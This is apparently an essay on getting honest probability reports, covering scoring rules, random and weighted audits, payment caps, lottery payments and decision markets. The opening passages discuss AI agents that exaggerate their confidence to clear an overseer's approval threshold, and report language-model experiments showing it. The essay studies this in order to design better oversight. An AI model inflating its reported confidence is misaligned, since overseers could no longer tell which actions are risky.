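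An overseer who knows B can allow for the exaggeration. Suppose he wants to approve only actions that are at least 80% likely to succeed, and B is 0.01. He should set the threshold at 0.8 + √B, or 0.9. Agents with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 will then report 0.9, while those below 0.8 would lose more score by exaggerating than they would gain from approval. He approves exactly the right actions, though a report of 0.9 could reflect any belief from 0.8 to 0.9. This works only if approval is worth the same on every task and B is at most 0.04. With a larger bonus, the threshold would have to be above 1, so some agents with beliefs below 0.8 will always be approved.

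Detecting the exaggeration from results takes a lot of data. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 scored reports are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. For an exaggeration of 0.05, the bound rises to about 2,400 reports.

The trilemma is that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, always report its exact chance of success and always get approval. Any two are possible. It can choose useful actions and ask for help when it is unsure, choose useful actions and exaggerate, or stick to safe actions that it can honestly call likely to succeed. The proof assumes that on some tasks the most useful action's chance of success is below the approval threshold, so the overseer refuses if the agent reports honestly. This nearly restates what a threshold is for, and the results about incentives are more informative.

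Those results also assume that the agent knows its chance of success and the overseer does not, and that the agent gets a score even on tasks the overseer refuses. In practice, refused tasks may never be carried out, and then there is no outcome to score. Honesty here means that each report equals the true probability for that task. An agent that succeeds on 85% of tasks could report 0.85 every time. Its reports would look accurate on average and always clear a threshold of 0.8, but the overseer would learn nothing about which tasks were risky.

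Lovén and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, with 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming. They generated up to 32 answers to each question and calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the words in each answer. A program that knew the correct answers then picked the one with the highest reward. Without a bonus, picking from 32 answers halved the Brier loss compared with taking the first. Adding a bonus weighted four times as heavily as the Brier score raised the loss by 41%. With a threshold of 0.7, on questions where the model's usual accuracy was below 0.7, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without picking. Two other models showed the same pattern. But the program was built to maximise the reward, so these results don't show whether a model trained on such a reward would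 learn to exaggerate.

Lovén and colleagues suggest two solutions, both of which give up some autonomy. The agent can commit in advance to passing doubtful tasks to a more capable person or model, but they simply assume that somebody can enforce the commitment. Alternatively, a separate model can report the probability. It receives no bonus for approval, so it has no incentive to exaggerate, but it must be as well informed about the task as the agent is. Small errors in its estimates hardly affect its average Brier score, but the number of risky actions they let through grows roughly in proportion to the size of the errors.

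## Can random spot checks restore honest reporting?

An auditor who decides what to check by looking at the reports gives forecasters a reason to lie. He can remove that reason by choosing at random. Suppose every forecast has the same chance c of a check, whatever the forecaster reports, and an unchecked forecast pays nothing. The expected payment is then

c × [p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)].

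When every forecast has the same chance of being checked, the expected score is the ordinary one multiplied by that chance, so under a proper rule the honest report still earns the most on average. The auditor need not reweight the scores and can pay every unchecked forecaster the same fixed sum without changing anyone's best report. The employer who checked all the confident reports and a tenth of the others could have kept people honest by checking a random tenth of all reports.

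Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for language models that rate the influence of several parts of an input at once. If each part's chance of being checked doesn't depend on the ratings, a rating that is off by d lowers the model's expected score by d² times that chance. Noise in the tests also lowers the score, but by the same amount for every rating, so the model can't avoid the loss by rating a part as unimportant.

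### How many checks are enough?

Honest reporting still maximizes the forecaster's expected reward from scoring at any check rate above zero, but she loses less by lying when checks are rare. With a reward of 1 − (r − x)² and a 10% check rate, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects 0.079 from an honest report and 0.075 from a report of 0.9. Lying lowers her expected reward by 0.004, compared with 0.04 if the employer scored everything. The forecaster who also receives a tenth of the number she reports, and who moved from 0.70 to 0.75 when every forecast was scored, moves to 1 at a 10% check rate. The employer can restore the original incentive by paying ten times as much for each forecast he checks.

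Rare checks also weaken the incentive to do any work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this in large courses where students grade one another's essays. With some probability a teaching assistant grades the essay too, and the student earns points for agreeing. Otherwise the student gets a fixed number of points. Careful grading is the best choice, whatever the other students do, if

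check rate × (points for careful grading − points for the best lazy grading) ≥ cost of the effort,

where the points are the averages a student expects when the assistant checks. The same condition applies to forecasts. Suppose a forecaster who does no research says 50% and expects a score of 0.75, while research would let her say 90% or 10% and expect 0.91. If the research costs her as much as 0.016 of payment, the employer has to check at least one forecast in ten.

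Gao and colleagues also asked whether a teacher could check fewer essays by using peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their reports relate to other people's, for the unchecked ones. They found that peer prediction requires more checks than giving a fixed reward for each unchecked essay. Students can agree with each other without reading anything, for example by grading on length or formatting, and peer prediction may reward this as much as careful work. The checks then have to be frequent enough to make careful grading worthwhile for a student even when everyone else is grading carelessly. With a fixed reward, the other students' grades don't matter, so the checks only have to make careful grading worth the effort. The result covers every peer prediction scheme they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how graders' opinions are distributed, although some schemes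 need extra conditions. It also assumes that the teacher can give out points freely, which is reasonable for course marks but not for money.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a common scale for such comparisons. A scheme scores 1 if it motivates people as much as checking every task would, and 0 if it motivates them no better than random payments. If expert checks are expensive, a peer prediction scheme that scores high on this scale could save a lot of money. This is compatible with the result of Gao and colleagues, who required that everyone find the honest outcome at least as attractive as any lazy arrangement they might coordinate on.

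### Weighting by the audit probability

An auditor may still want to check some reports more often than others. If people act on every forecast above 80%, mistakes there do more harm. He can do this without encouraging lies if he pays S(r, x)/c(r) for a checked report and nothing for an unchecked one, where c(r) is the audit probability for a report of r. The forecaster then expects

c(r) × [p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)] / c(r).

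Inverse-probability weighting divides each audited forecast's score by the probability that it was audited. The audit probability then cancels, which leaves the ordinary expected score and makes the honest report best again. Decision markets can use the same method, with the probability of choosing an option in place of the audit probability.

The employer in the earlier example, who always checks reports above 0.8 and checks one in ten of the others, could multiply the payment by ten for checked reports of 0.8 or lower. With a reward of 1 − (r − x)², a forecaster who believes 0.7 would then earn an average of 0.79 by reporting honestly, up from 0.079, and would still earn 0.78 by reporting just above 0.8. Adding a constant to the score would also be harmless again, because paying ten times the constant on one in ten of the lower reports adds the same average amount as paying it once on every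 higher report.

Every report must have some chance of being checked. If the employer never checks reports below 0.2, those reports have no score to multiply and always receive zero. Forecasters will then never report below 0.2 if scores are rewards, and will always do so if scores are penalties.

The auditor also has to know the chance that each report is checked. This is easier than in the case of the secret weapons programme, where the scorer could only estimate how often each answer comes to light, because the auditor sets the chances himself. But he has to stick to them. Suppose he plans to check 10% of the reports up to 0.8 but checks only 9.8%, while still multiplying their scores by ten. A forecaster who believes 0.7 then expects 0.774 from honesty and 0.78 from exaggerating to just above 0.8. If he checks only 5%, her expected score from honesty falls to 0.395. An error of the same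 proportion for every report does no harm, since it only scales the payments.

The draw also must not depend on anything except the report. An auditor who checks a claim because he has heard it was wrong is selecting on the outcome, so some outcomes are again scored more often than others.

Finally, the check must not change the outcome. Suppose an engineer believes that a pump has a 30% chance of failing this month. If the inspector who checks it also replaces worn parts, checked pumps may fail only 10% of the time, and the engineer's best report is then 10%. The same problem arises when people read a forecast and act on it, so some designs score only answers that nobody has read.

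### Large payments and caps

At a 5% audit rate, the auditor has to multiply each payment by 20. A forecaster with a perfect score then gets 20 times the normal payment when checked and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the budget caps payments at 10, so the auditor pays the smaller of 10 and 20 × (1 − (r − x)²). The cap applies when (r − x)² is at most one half, which means the report is within about 0.71 of the outcome. A report between about 0.29 and 0.71 is that close to both possible outcomes, so it always pays 10. No report can pay more, so every forecaster, even one who is nearly certain, can maximize her expected payment by reporting 50%.

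A looser cap distorts reporting less, but confident forecasters still misreport. With a cap of 18, forecasters who think the event's probability is between 0.32 and 0.68 report honestly. Those who think it is higher report 0.68, because a higher report would earn no more if the event happens and less if it doesn't.

Limits on losses push people the other way, toward reporting 0 or 1. Suppose the auditor charges 20 × (r − x)² but can't collect more than 10. When checked, a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses 4.2 on average if she reports honestly. If she reports 1, she loses nothing when the event happens and 10 when it doesn't, for an average of 3. Under this cap, anyone who thinks the event more likely than not minimizes their expected loss by reporting 1, and anyone who thinks it less likely does so by reporting 0.

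The auditor can stay within a payment limit by shrinking all payments instead of cutting off the largest ones. In the example with a cap of 10, he pays 10 × (1 − (r − x)²) for a checked forecast. Honest reporting again maximizes the forecaster's expected payment, though a lie costs her half as much as it would with a multiplier of 20. If the audit probability depends on the report, he has to shrink every payment by the same factor, which must be small enough to keep payments for the least-checked reports within the limit.

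### Noise

Weighting keeps the average payment right but makes individual payments erratic. The auditor can reduce the noise by paying a baseline m(r) to everybody, checked or not, and dividing only the difference from the baseline by the audit probability. A checked forecaster then receives

m(r) + (S(r, x) − m(r)) / c(r).

On average she still gets S(r, x), whatever baseline the auditor chooses. A good choice is the expected score of an honest forecaster who reports r, which is 1 − r(1 − r) for the reward 1 − (r − x)². The table shows the payments for a forecaster who always reports 0.9 and is right nine times in ten.

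| | Score everything | Check 5%, pay 20 times the score | Check 5%, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 4.11 | 1.07 |
| Highest and lowest payment | 0.99 and 0.19 | 19.80 and 0 | 2.51 and −13.49 |
| Forecasts needed to measure the average to within about 0.1 | 23 | 6,750 | 460 |
| Checks needed | 23 | 340 | 23 |

With the baseline, the auditor needs no more checks than if he scored everything. Errors in the audit chances also do less harm. The forecaster who faced a 9.8% check rate when the auditor assumed 10% now expects the correct 0.79 from honesty, because her baseline already equals her expected score. The disadvantage is that she is fined 13.49 if she is wrong and the auditor checks. Many employers could not collect that fine, and a limit on fines would make people exaggerate their forecasts.

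The home-exam scheme of Meir and colleagues has this form. The teacher checks a student's claim of r with probability r, and the grade for unchecked students is the baseline.

### Risk aversion and lottery payments

So far the forecaster has cared only about her average payment. Suppose instead that she values a payment at its square root, so that 4 is worth twice as much to her as 1. Even when every forecast is scored, the reward 1 − (r − x)² leads her to report about 0.83 when she believes 0.9, because a cautious report gives her steadier payments. Random checks at a fixed rate don't change this. Weighted checks make it much worse, because she also prefers reports that attract more checks. Suppose the employer always checks reports above 0.8, checks a tenth of the others and weights the payments correctly. If she believes 0.7, an honest report is worth 0.28 to her on average, and a report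 just above 0.8 is worth 0.87.

Economists correct for attitudes to risk with the binarized scoring rule, under which a better score gives the forecaster a better chance of winning a fixed prize. In the version in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009), the experimenter computes her prediction error, draws a random number, and awards the prize if the error is smaller than the number. With squared error and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a report r and outcome x give her a 1 − (r − x)² probability of winning. Because there are only two possible payments, anyone who prefers winning to losing wants the highest chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk, and she gets it by reporting honestly.

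The lottery also works with audits. If the employer checks a report of 0.8 or lower, he lets the forecaster win with probability 1 − (r − x)². If he checks a higher report, he lets her win with a tenth of that probability. Before she knows whether she will be checked, a forecaster who believes 0.7 has a 7.9% chance of the prize if she is honest and a 7.8% chance if she exaggerates. Honesty is now best whatever her attitude to risk, but it raises her chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point. A chance of winning can't be above 100%, so the employer has to shrink the chances as he would shrink payments under a cap.

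Experiments disagree about how well people respond to this rule. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui reported that people's answers were closer to the true probability than under the ordinary quadratic rule. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that explaining the incentives made people report less honestly, with reports systematically too close to the centre. When people could choose among the underlying payment schemes, most did not choose the one that theory says is best. In an earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), error rates exceeded 40% when participants had clear information about the incentives, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of the incentives.

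The payments may explain this. Someone who believes the probability is 0.9 and reports it has a 99% chance of winning if the event happens and 19% if it doesn't. If she reports 0.7, the chances are 91% and 51%. Reporting 0.7 looks safer, but it lowers her overall chance of winning from 91% to 87%. Danz and colleagues suggest that people misperceive the incentives. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, but did not test whether new participants would behave the same way.

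Simple questions may do about as well as incentive schemes. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, in which incentive schemes, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data than asking people without paying for accuracy. An auditor might do better to tell forecasters that honest reporting pays best than to show them the formula.

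Lottery payments don't help if the forecaster cares about the event itself. In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) points out that nearly all methods of eliciting beliefs assume the forecaster values the prize equally whatever happens. If a party supporter believes her party has a 50% chance of winning an election, but would enjoy the prize twice as much after a victory, her best report is 67%. That is the same report she should give if her forecast were twice as likely to be scored after a victory.

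Tsakas tests for this with one extra question. After the supporter has given her forecast, the experimenter offers her a choice of two coin tosses. One pays both the prize and a donation to her party's campaign, or neither. The other pays either the prize or the donation, but never both. The donation makes victory a little more likely, so if she prefers the first toss, she values the prize more when her party wins and has therefore overstated its chances. If she prefers the second, she has understated them. Her answer shows the direction of the misreport but not its size.

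### Getting by with fewer checks

An auditor can sometimes save work by letting the check rate depend on the report, even without weighting. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) considers students who grade an assignment as good or bad and earn a reward only if a teaching assistant checks them and agrees. In one example, 80% of assignments are good, each grader is right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading. A student who says "good" without reading agrees with the assistant 74% of the time. An instructor who uses a single check rate must check half of all reports to make reading worthwhile.

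The instructor needs fewer checks if he checks about 10% of the "good" reports and 29% of the "bad" ones. A lazy "good" is likely to match the assistant's grade but rarely earns anything because it is rarely checked, while a lazy "bad" is checked more often but usually fails, so the two are worth the same. With three students per assignment, the assistant has to grade 18% of assignments instead of 50%. The saving shrinks with more students per assignment, since at least one is more likely to say "bad". The instructor also has to ignore the assistant's grade for some students even when he has it. If he used it for everyone, the lazy "good" would become attractive again and he would need more checks. He has to know how common good work is and how accurate the graders are to calculate the rates.

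Meir and colleagues studied how few checks a home exam needs if a second exam reveals a student's ability exactly. In their scheme, the teacher chooses a cutoff, and anyone who claims less gets the cutoff grade without a check. She checks a higher claim r with probability

(r − cutoff) / (r + f),

where −f is the lowest grade she may give. A student whose claim holds up gets r, and a liar gets −f. With a cutoff of 0.5 and no negative grades, she checks a claim of 0.8 with probability 0.375. A liar who claims 0.8 expects 0.625 × 0.8, or 0.5, which he could have had without lying. If she may give grades as low as −1, she needs to check only 17% of those claims.

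The drawback is that weak students get higher grades than they deserve. Meir and colleagues proved that no other scheme both needs fewer checks and inflates grades less, among schemes where honesty is always a best choice, honest students never get less than their true grade, and no grade is below −f. They calculated that, for the distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, the teacher could check 20% of students, give no negative grades, and inflate grades by less than 5% of the grade on average.

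The scheme fails when the second exam is noisy, because an honest student who has a bad day appears to have lied. Probability forecasts are an extreme case, since the outcome is always 0 or 1 and never matches a report of 0.7. Meir and colleagues' solutions for noisy checks rely on proper scoring rules and require many checks. The simplest, described above, checks a claim of r with probability r, so the teacher checks about half the class if abilities are spread evenly.

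Reducing the checks or the grade inflation further requires harsh penalties. In one version the teacher checks a claim of r with probability √r/2 and inflates nobody's grade by more than 0.15 on average. An excellent student who honestly claims 1 then gets 3.15 if the teacher doesn't check and −0.85 if she does, even if the second exam is perfect. Meir and colleagues conjecture that, without negative grades, no scheme for noisy checks beats a mixture of checking everybody and giving everybody full marks.

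### A floor under the audits

Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise for auditing explanations from language models. The auditor spreads a small share of the checks evenly over all parts of the input and allocates the rest in proportion to the model's importance ratings. This requires no extra checks, and a model can no longer avoid being checked by rating everything as unimportant.

They proved that honest ratings beat rating every part zero if the share of evenly spread checks is above a certain threshold. Write Δ for a part's true influence, m for the number of parts, and v for the noise in a part's estimate, which is Δ(1 − Δ)/3 with three tests per part. The threshold is

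1 / (1 + B), where B = (sum of Δ) × (sum of Δ²) / (m × sum of Δv).

The size of the threshold depends on the influences, though Zhang and colleagues call it small. With five parts, the threshold is 10% if one part has an influence of 1, another has 0.5 and the rest have none. It is 45% if two parts have an influence of 0.5 and the rest have none, because noise then makes up more of the penalty for honesty. The theorem also does not establish whether the model could gain by shading only some of its ratings.

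They tested this by simulation, using answers from the same five commercial models to 200 questions from each of four public test sets on social bias, school mathematics, reading across several paragraphs, and yes-or-no reasoning. For each of the 4,000 cases, a program searched for the ratings that would earn the highest score, adjusting one part at a time. When 10% of the checks were spread evenly, about 98% of the program's ratings were honest, up from 63% without this floor. With fixed random checks, all of its ratings were honest. The logarithmic rule and another proper rule gave the same 98% on a smaller sample. These figures describe the score-maximising program, not the models themselves.

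Such a floor is less effective for single forecasts. The employer who checks all reports above 0.8 and one in ten of the others has a floor of 10%. Without weighting, a forecaster who believes 0.9 still does better to report 0.8 if a check can only cost her money. One yes-or-no outcome is much noisier than the average of three tests, so an honest forecaster has more to lose from a check. Weighting removes the remaining incentive to lie, and the floor limits how large the payments become. If every report has at least a 10% chance of a check, no payment is multiplied by more than ten. The floor for each part is lower when the auditor divides his checks among many parts. With two checks for ten parts and a tenth of the checks spread evenly, a part that the model rates zero has a 2% chance of a check, so its multiplier is 50.

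## What if the forecast decides which outcome is ever observed?

When people use forecasts to choose between options, the option they reject never produces a result. This differs from an auditor skipping a forecast, because the event still happens and somebody could look up the result later. Suppose a company can launch only one of two products, A and B. It asks an expert for the chance that each would succeed, launches the one with the higher forecast, and pays her 1 − (r − x)² for that forecast alone. She believes that A has a 0.5 chance of success and B has a 0.1 chance.

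If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company launches A and she expects to be paid 0.75. If she reports 0.09 for A and 0.1 for B, the company launches B and she expects to be paid 0.91. She therefore expects to be paid more for advice that cuts the company's chance of success from 50% to 10%. Her lie about A doesn't reduce her payment, because A never goes on sale and nobody can show she was wrong.

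An honest forecast for a product with success probability p scores 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is lowest at p = 0.5 and highest at p = 0 or 1. The forecaster therefore prefers the product whose result is easier to predict. If A is the better product, she gains by steering the company to B whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1. Her gain is the difference between the probabilities multiplied by 1 minus their sum. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, as here, that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. With 0.9 and 0.6 she has no reason to steer, because the better product is also the more predictable one. This problem arises mainly where most options fail, as with new drugs or new businesses.

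Decision markets have the same problem. They forecast the result of each option so that their prices can help people choose one. Each option has its own market, and the operator cancels all trades on the options that nobody carries out. The idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who in *My Best Idea* (2026) dates his first post about it to April 1996.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. Traders take turns revising the forecasts, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous trader's forecast. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, whose forecast she didn't change,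 so she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she expects to earn 2/9.

### Why a different scoring rule doesn't help

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that switching to another standard scoring rule does not solve the problem. A scoring rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so that a forecast of 0.9 followed by success gets the same score as a forecast of 0.1 followed by failure. The Brier and logarithmic rules are symmetric. According to the version of the theorem in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), no symmetric rule leads a single expert to reveal both the best option and its true chances if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

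When an option can only succeed or fail, an honest expert's expected score is a convex function G(p) of its chance of success p. Under a symmetric rule, G is symmetric around 1/2, and if the rule is also strictly proper, G falls all the way from p = 0 to p = 1/2. So when neither option is more likely to succeed than to fail, she expects a higher score if the decision maker takes the worse one. For example, if the chances of success are 0.5 and 0.25, she expects −0.69 under the logarithmic rule if he takes the better option and −0.56 if he takes the worse one.

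Othman and Sandholm also pointed out that a decision maker who always takes the best-looking option can't reward honesty about every option under any scoring rule, symmetric or otherwise. This is because the expert's forecast for an option that he is certain to reject never affects her payment.

### Sometimes taking the worse option

A method of choosing has full support if every option has a chance above zero of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. Chen and colleagues proved that full support is necessary if honesty is to be the only best report and nobody is to gain by influencing the choice. If some option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make honesty the only best report for both. Full support is also sufficient, because the decision maker can divide any strictly proper score by the chance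 the chosen option had of being selected. This is the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects for uneven audits.

Suppose the company launches the product with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other product 10% of the time. The table shows the expert's expected score from reporting honestly and from lying about A.

| | Honest: 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B | Lie: 0.09 for A, 0.1 for B |
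|---|---|---|
| Always launch the higher forecast, ordinary score | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Launch it nine times in ten, ordinary score | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Launch it nine times in ten, score divided by the chance | 1.66 | 1.49 |

Choosing at random is not enough, because the expert still gains by lying if the company uses the ordinary score. If the company instead divides the launched product's score by the probability of launching it, she expects to earn the same total as if both products were launched and scored. She can then no longer gain by steering the company's choice, and misstating A lowers her expected earnings by 0.17.

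Even with honest forecasts, the company launches the worse option one time in ten, so it succeeds only 46% of the time, compared with 50% if it always launched A. In general, its success rate falls by the probability of launching the worse option times the difference between the two options' success rates. With a 99/1 choice it would succeed 49.6% of the time, but it would then have to multiply the score for the unlikely option by 100. Under the 90/10 choice, the expert usually receives about 0.83, but when the company launches B she receives 9.9 if it fails and 1.9 if it succeeds.

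A small loss on average may still be unacceptable. A hospital can't give a patient a treatment it believes is dangerous, even one time in a hundred, to keep its forecasters honest. Hudson adds that the division requires the exact probability of choosing an option, which people often don't know. When the expert is a program that learns from its scores, it also needs a very large number of training examples if some options are very unlikely to be chosen.

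In a decision market, the operator uses the final prices to set each option's chance of being chosen, then divides each trader's reward by the chance of the option taken. In the solar example, the trader who corrects the solar forecast then earns 2/9 on average, the same as she could have gained by lying, even if the company rarely picks solar. She would now lose 0.32 on average by claiming that wind has no chance. The operator doesn't have to announce the method of choosing in advance. He can look at the final prices and then give the options any chances above zero, provided that traders believe he will do this and will divide their rewards by those chances.

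The theorem covers traders who think only about the payment for their current forecast. Someone who trades more than once may gain by misleading other traders and correcting them later. Chen and colleagues argue that prices eventually reflect even these traders' information if what a trader knows about one option has no bearing on the other options. They left open the more realistic case in which a trader who learns something about solar power also learns something about wind.

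### Paying for a recommendation

A company that is unwilling to launch the worse product could ask the expert only which product to launch and how likely that product is to succeed, and always follow her advice. She is then honest if she owns a stake in the result. Suppose that when she reports r, she pays r²/2 for r shares, each of which pays 1 if the product succeeds. If she believes the probability of success is p and reports it honestly, her expected profit is p²/2, which is 0.125 for A and 0.005 for B. She therefore recommends A and reports 0.5.

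These are the same contracts that make up the Brier score, and her payment is half the Brier reward, minus 0.5 if the product fails. Earlier, a fixed amount for one outcome made no difference because the forecaster couldn't affect the weather. Here the expert's advice affects the outcome, so the deduction gives her a reason to want the product to succeed. It also breaks the symmetry that Othman and Sandholm's theorem depends on.

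Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, proved that every payment of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. They also proved that, apart from the recommendation itself, the company can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of following it. For example, if one product is sure to earn 50 and another is equally likely to earn 0 or 100, the expert has no incentive to tell the company which of the two it is launching.

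Any payment for more detail would lead her to recommend whatever is easy to predict. In one of their examples, the best action makes several outcomes equally likely, and a bad action always leads to the same poor result. If the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and the company pays her the Brier reward for predicting the outcome, she expects 0.1 from recommending the best action and 1 from recommending the bad one.

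Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that if the company consults several experts, it must not let them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice. Each expert's stake also has to match what the company wants, so the company must be able to put a value on every outcome. That is straightforward for profits, but Hudson points out that it is often difficult elsewhere, and that it can fail if an outcome changes what the decision maker values or his ability to report those values honestly.

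### Competition between two predictors

Hudson's own proposal needs neither random choices nor a value for every outcome. The decision maker asks two or more predictors about every option and gives each one its ordinary score minus the average score of the others. If A and B are the only options and both predictors honestly report 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, each gets zero whichever product the company launches. Neither benefits from the higher score that B offers, because the other would earn it too.

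The company also needs a way to combine forecasts that disagree. Suppose it uses the higher forecast for each product. If both predictors report 0.09 for A, the company launches B and they tie. Either predictor can do better by reporting 0.5 for A, because the company then launches A and that predictor wins by 0.41², or about 0.17. If both instead exaggerate B to 0.6, either can switch to 0.1 without changing the launch, since the other's 0.6 still counts, and win by 0.25. The only sets of reports that neither predictor would want to change are those in which the company launches A and both predictors are honest about A.

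Hudson proved this for any number of options and outcomes, and proved that no other kind of symmetric rule achieves it. If there are exactly two predictors and the company's preferences satisfy a standard condition, the company can average the forecasts instead of taking the more favourable one. Forecasts for rejected options can still be somewhat wrong, because the predictors' earnings don't depend on them.

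The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a predictor can gain by lying. Suppose both predictors put A at 0.5, but one knows that B's probability is 0.1, while the other thinks it is 0.45. If the better-informed predictor is honest, the company averages the forecasts, launches A, and the two tie. If it reports 0 for A instead, the averages are 0.25 for A and 0.275 for B, so the company launches B, and the better-informed predictor expects to outscore the other by 0.35², or about 0.12. The last trader in the solar example had the same motive, since she could profit only where she knew more than the market.

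Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Another network, with random settings, supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured the actions with the best forecasts. Hudson trained the predictors so that they could improve their scores by influencing the choice. With ordinary scoring, they became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions dropped sharply after early gains, and the decision maker's results levelled off early. With competitive scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving.

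In one version, each predictor competed against a copy that made identical forecasts. In another, Hudson switched off random parts of the network to get two different forecasts from it. The two versions did about equally well when training started from scratch. When Hudson began with predictors that had already learned to steer, the version with differing forecasts corrected them faster than the version with identical forecasts, and faster than training in which steering brought no reward. This is some evidence that competition can work when predictors disagree. But Hudson built the incentive to steer into the training, so the experiment tests the remedy, not whether ordinary training would produce steering.

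### Do conditional prices show the effect of a decision?

Even if nobody tries to steer the choice, it is still unclear whether a decision market gives the decision maker the number he needs. Hanson's more ambitious proposal is futarchy, a form of government in which voters choose the goals and markets choose the policies. The government adopts a policy if traders expect national income to be higher with it than without it.

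If the operator cancels a bet unless the government adopts a policy, the bet's price reflects what traders expect in the cases where the government adopts it. The government wants to know what effect adopting the policy would have, which can be different. The same problem arises in economics and medicine. For example, people with high levels of vitamin D die at a lower rate than people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner and smoke less, so the difference in death rates is weak evidence of what the vitamin does.

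Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) uses market prices to estimate how the possible withdrawal of a Democratic candidate named Platner would affect his party's chances. It compares changes in the price of his leaving the race with changes in the price of a Democratic win. If the first rose by 50 points and the second by 5, his leaving would seem to raise the party's chance of winning by 10 points. The post estimates a gain of about 10 points with an unknown replacement. This assumes that the news affected the party's chances only by changing the chance of his leaving. A scandal that made him more likely to leave and also hurt the party would have distorted the estimate. The post recommends trading the conditional bets directly, as Hanson proposes, but a version of the same problem can affect those too.

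*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, argues that a price conditional on a decision can fail to reflect the decision's effect. In one example, a company's chair may secretly hate the chief executive. Traders think that firing him would help the company a little, but that if the chair fires him, she probably does hate him and may damage the company to hurt him. The price conditional on firing him is then low, even though firing him would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post that Dynomight dates to 2015, had already made the general argument.

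Dynomight argues that the problem can remain under futarchy, where the market makes the decision and no chair with hidden motives is involved. The argument uses an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay a dollar if it lands heads. When trading ends, the operator flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

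Suppose the operator reveals, a day before trading ends, whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price rises to a dollar, the operator flips it and the buyers win. If it always lands tails, its price falls, the operator flips A instead and the buyers of B get their money back. Before the announcement, a contract on B is therefore worth buying at any price below a dollar, even though B is slightly less likely than A to land heads. If there is a one in ten chance that the operator flips the wrong coin after the announcement, the fair price is still 93 cents.

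Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market, and the price of B rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. The article argues that the case is artificial, because people rarely know such exact odds or know that the answer will come out just before the decision. It also reports that Manifold users won a rock-paper-scissors match 4–3 when conditional markets picked their moves. A side that picked at random would win such a match about half the time, so the result is almost no evidence that the markets picked good moves.

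The high early price of B does no harm in this version, because prices are accurate by the time the operator acts. He gets heads about 84% of the time by flipping B when it always lands heads and A otherwise. Dynomight therefore proposed a harder version in which the market may end before the operator reveals the nature of B. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market ends and a 1 in 30 chance that the operator reveals B's nature.

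Take 200 such markets in which B has the higher price. In about 100 of them the end comes first, the operator flips B, and 59 of the contracts pay. In the other 100 the announcement comes first, so 59 contracts pay and the operator refunds 41. In total, 118 of the 159 contracts he didn't refund pay, so the fair price of B is 74 cents. If the end then comes first, he flips the 59% coin instead of the 60% coin. He loses only one point here, but if the chance that B always lands heads were 45%, the same calculation would give a price of 62 cents, and he would flip B even though A is 15 points better.

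### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that the prices in both coin examples are badly biased, but disagreed about how much this matters. He argued that the bias arises when traders set a price, new information arrives, and somebody then decides. He had already listed this "decision selection bias" as a potential problem in *Conditional Markets*, an early set of slides, and he thinks a careful designer can avoid it.

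His solution for the harder coin example is to open a new market just before each moment when the operator might act, with contracts on flipping A, flipping B and waiting. No news can then arrive between the price and the flip. Of 100 contracts on B that the operator doesn't refund, 59 pay out, so B costs 59 cents and A costs 60. The prices now show the effect of each choice. If nothing forces an early end, waiting is worth about 84 cents, so the prices also show that the operator should wait for the announcement.

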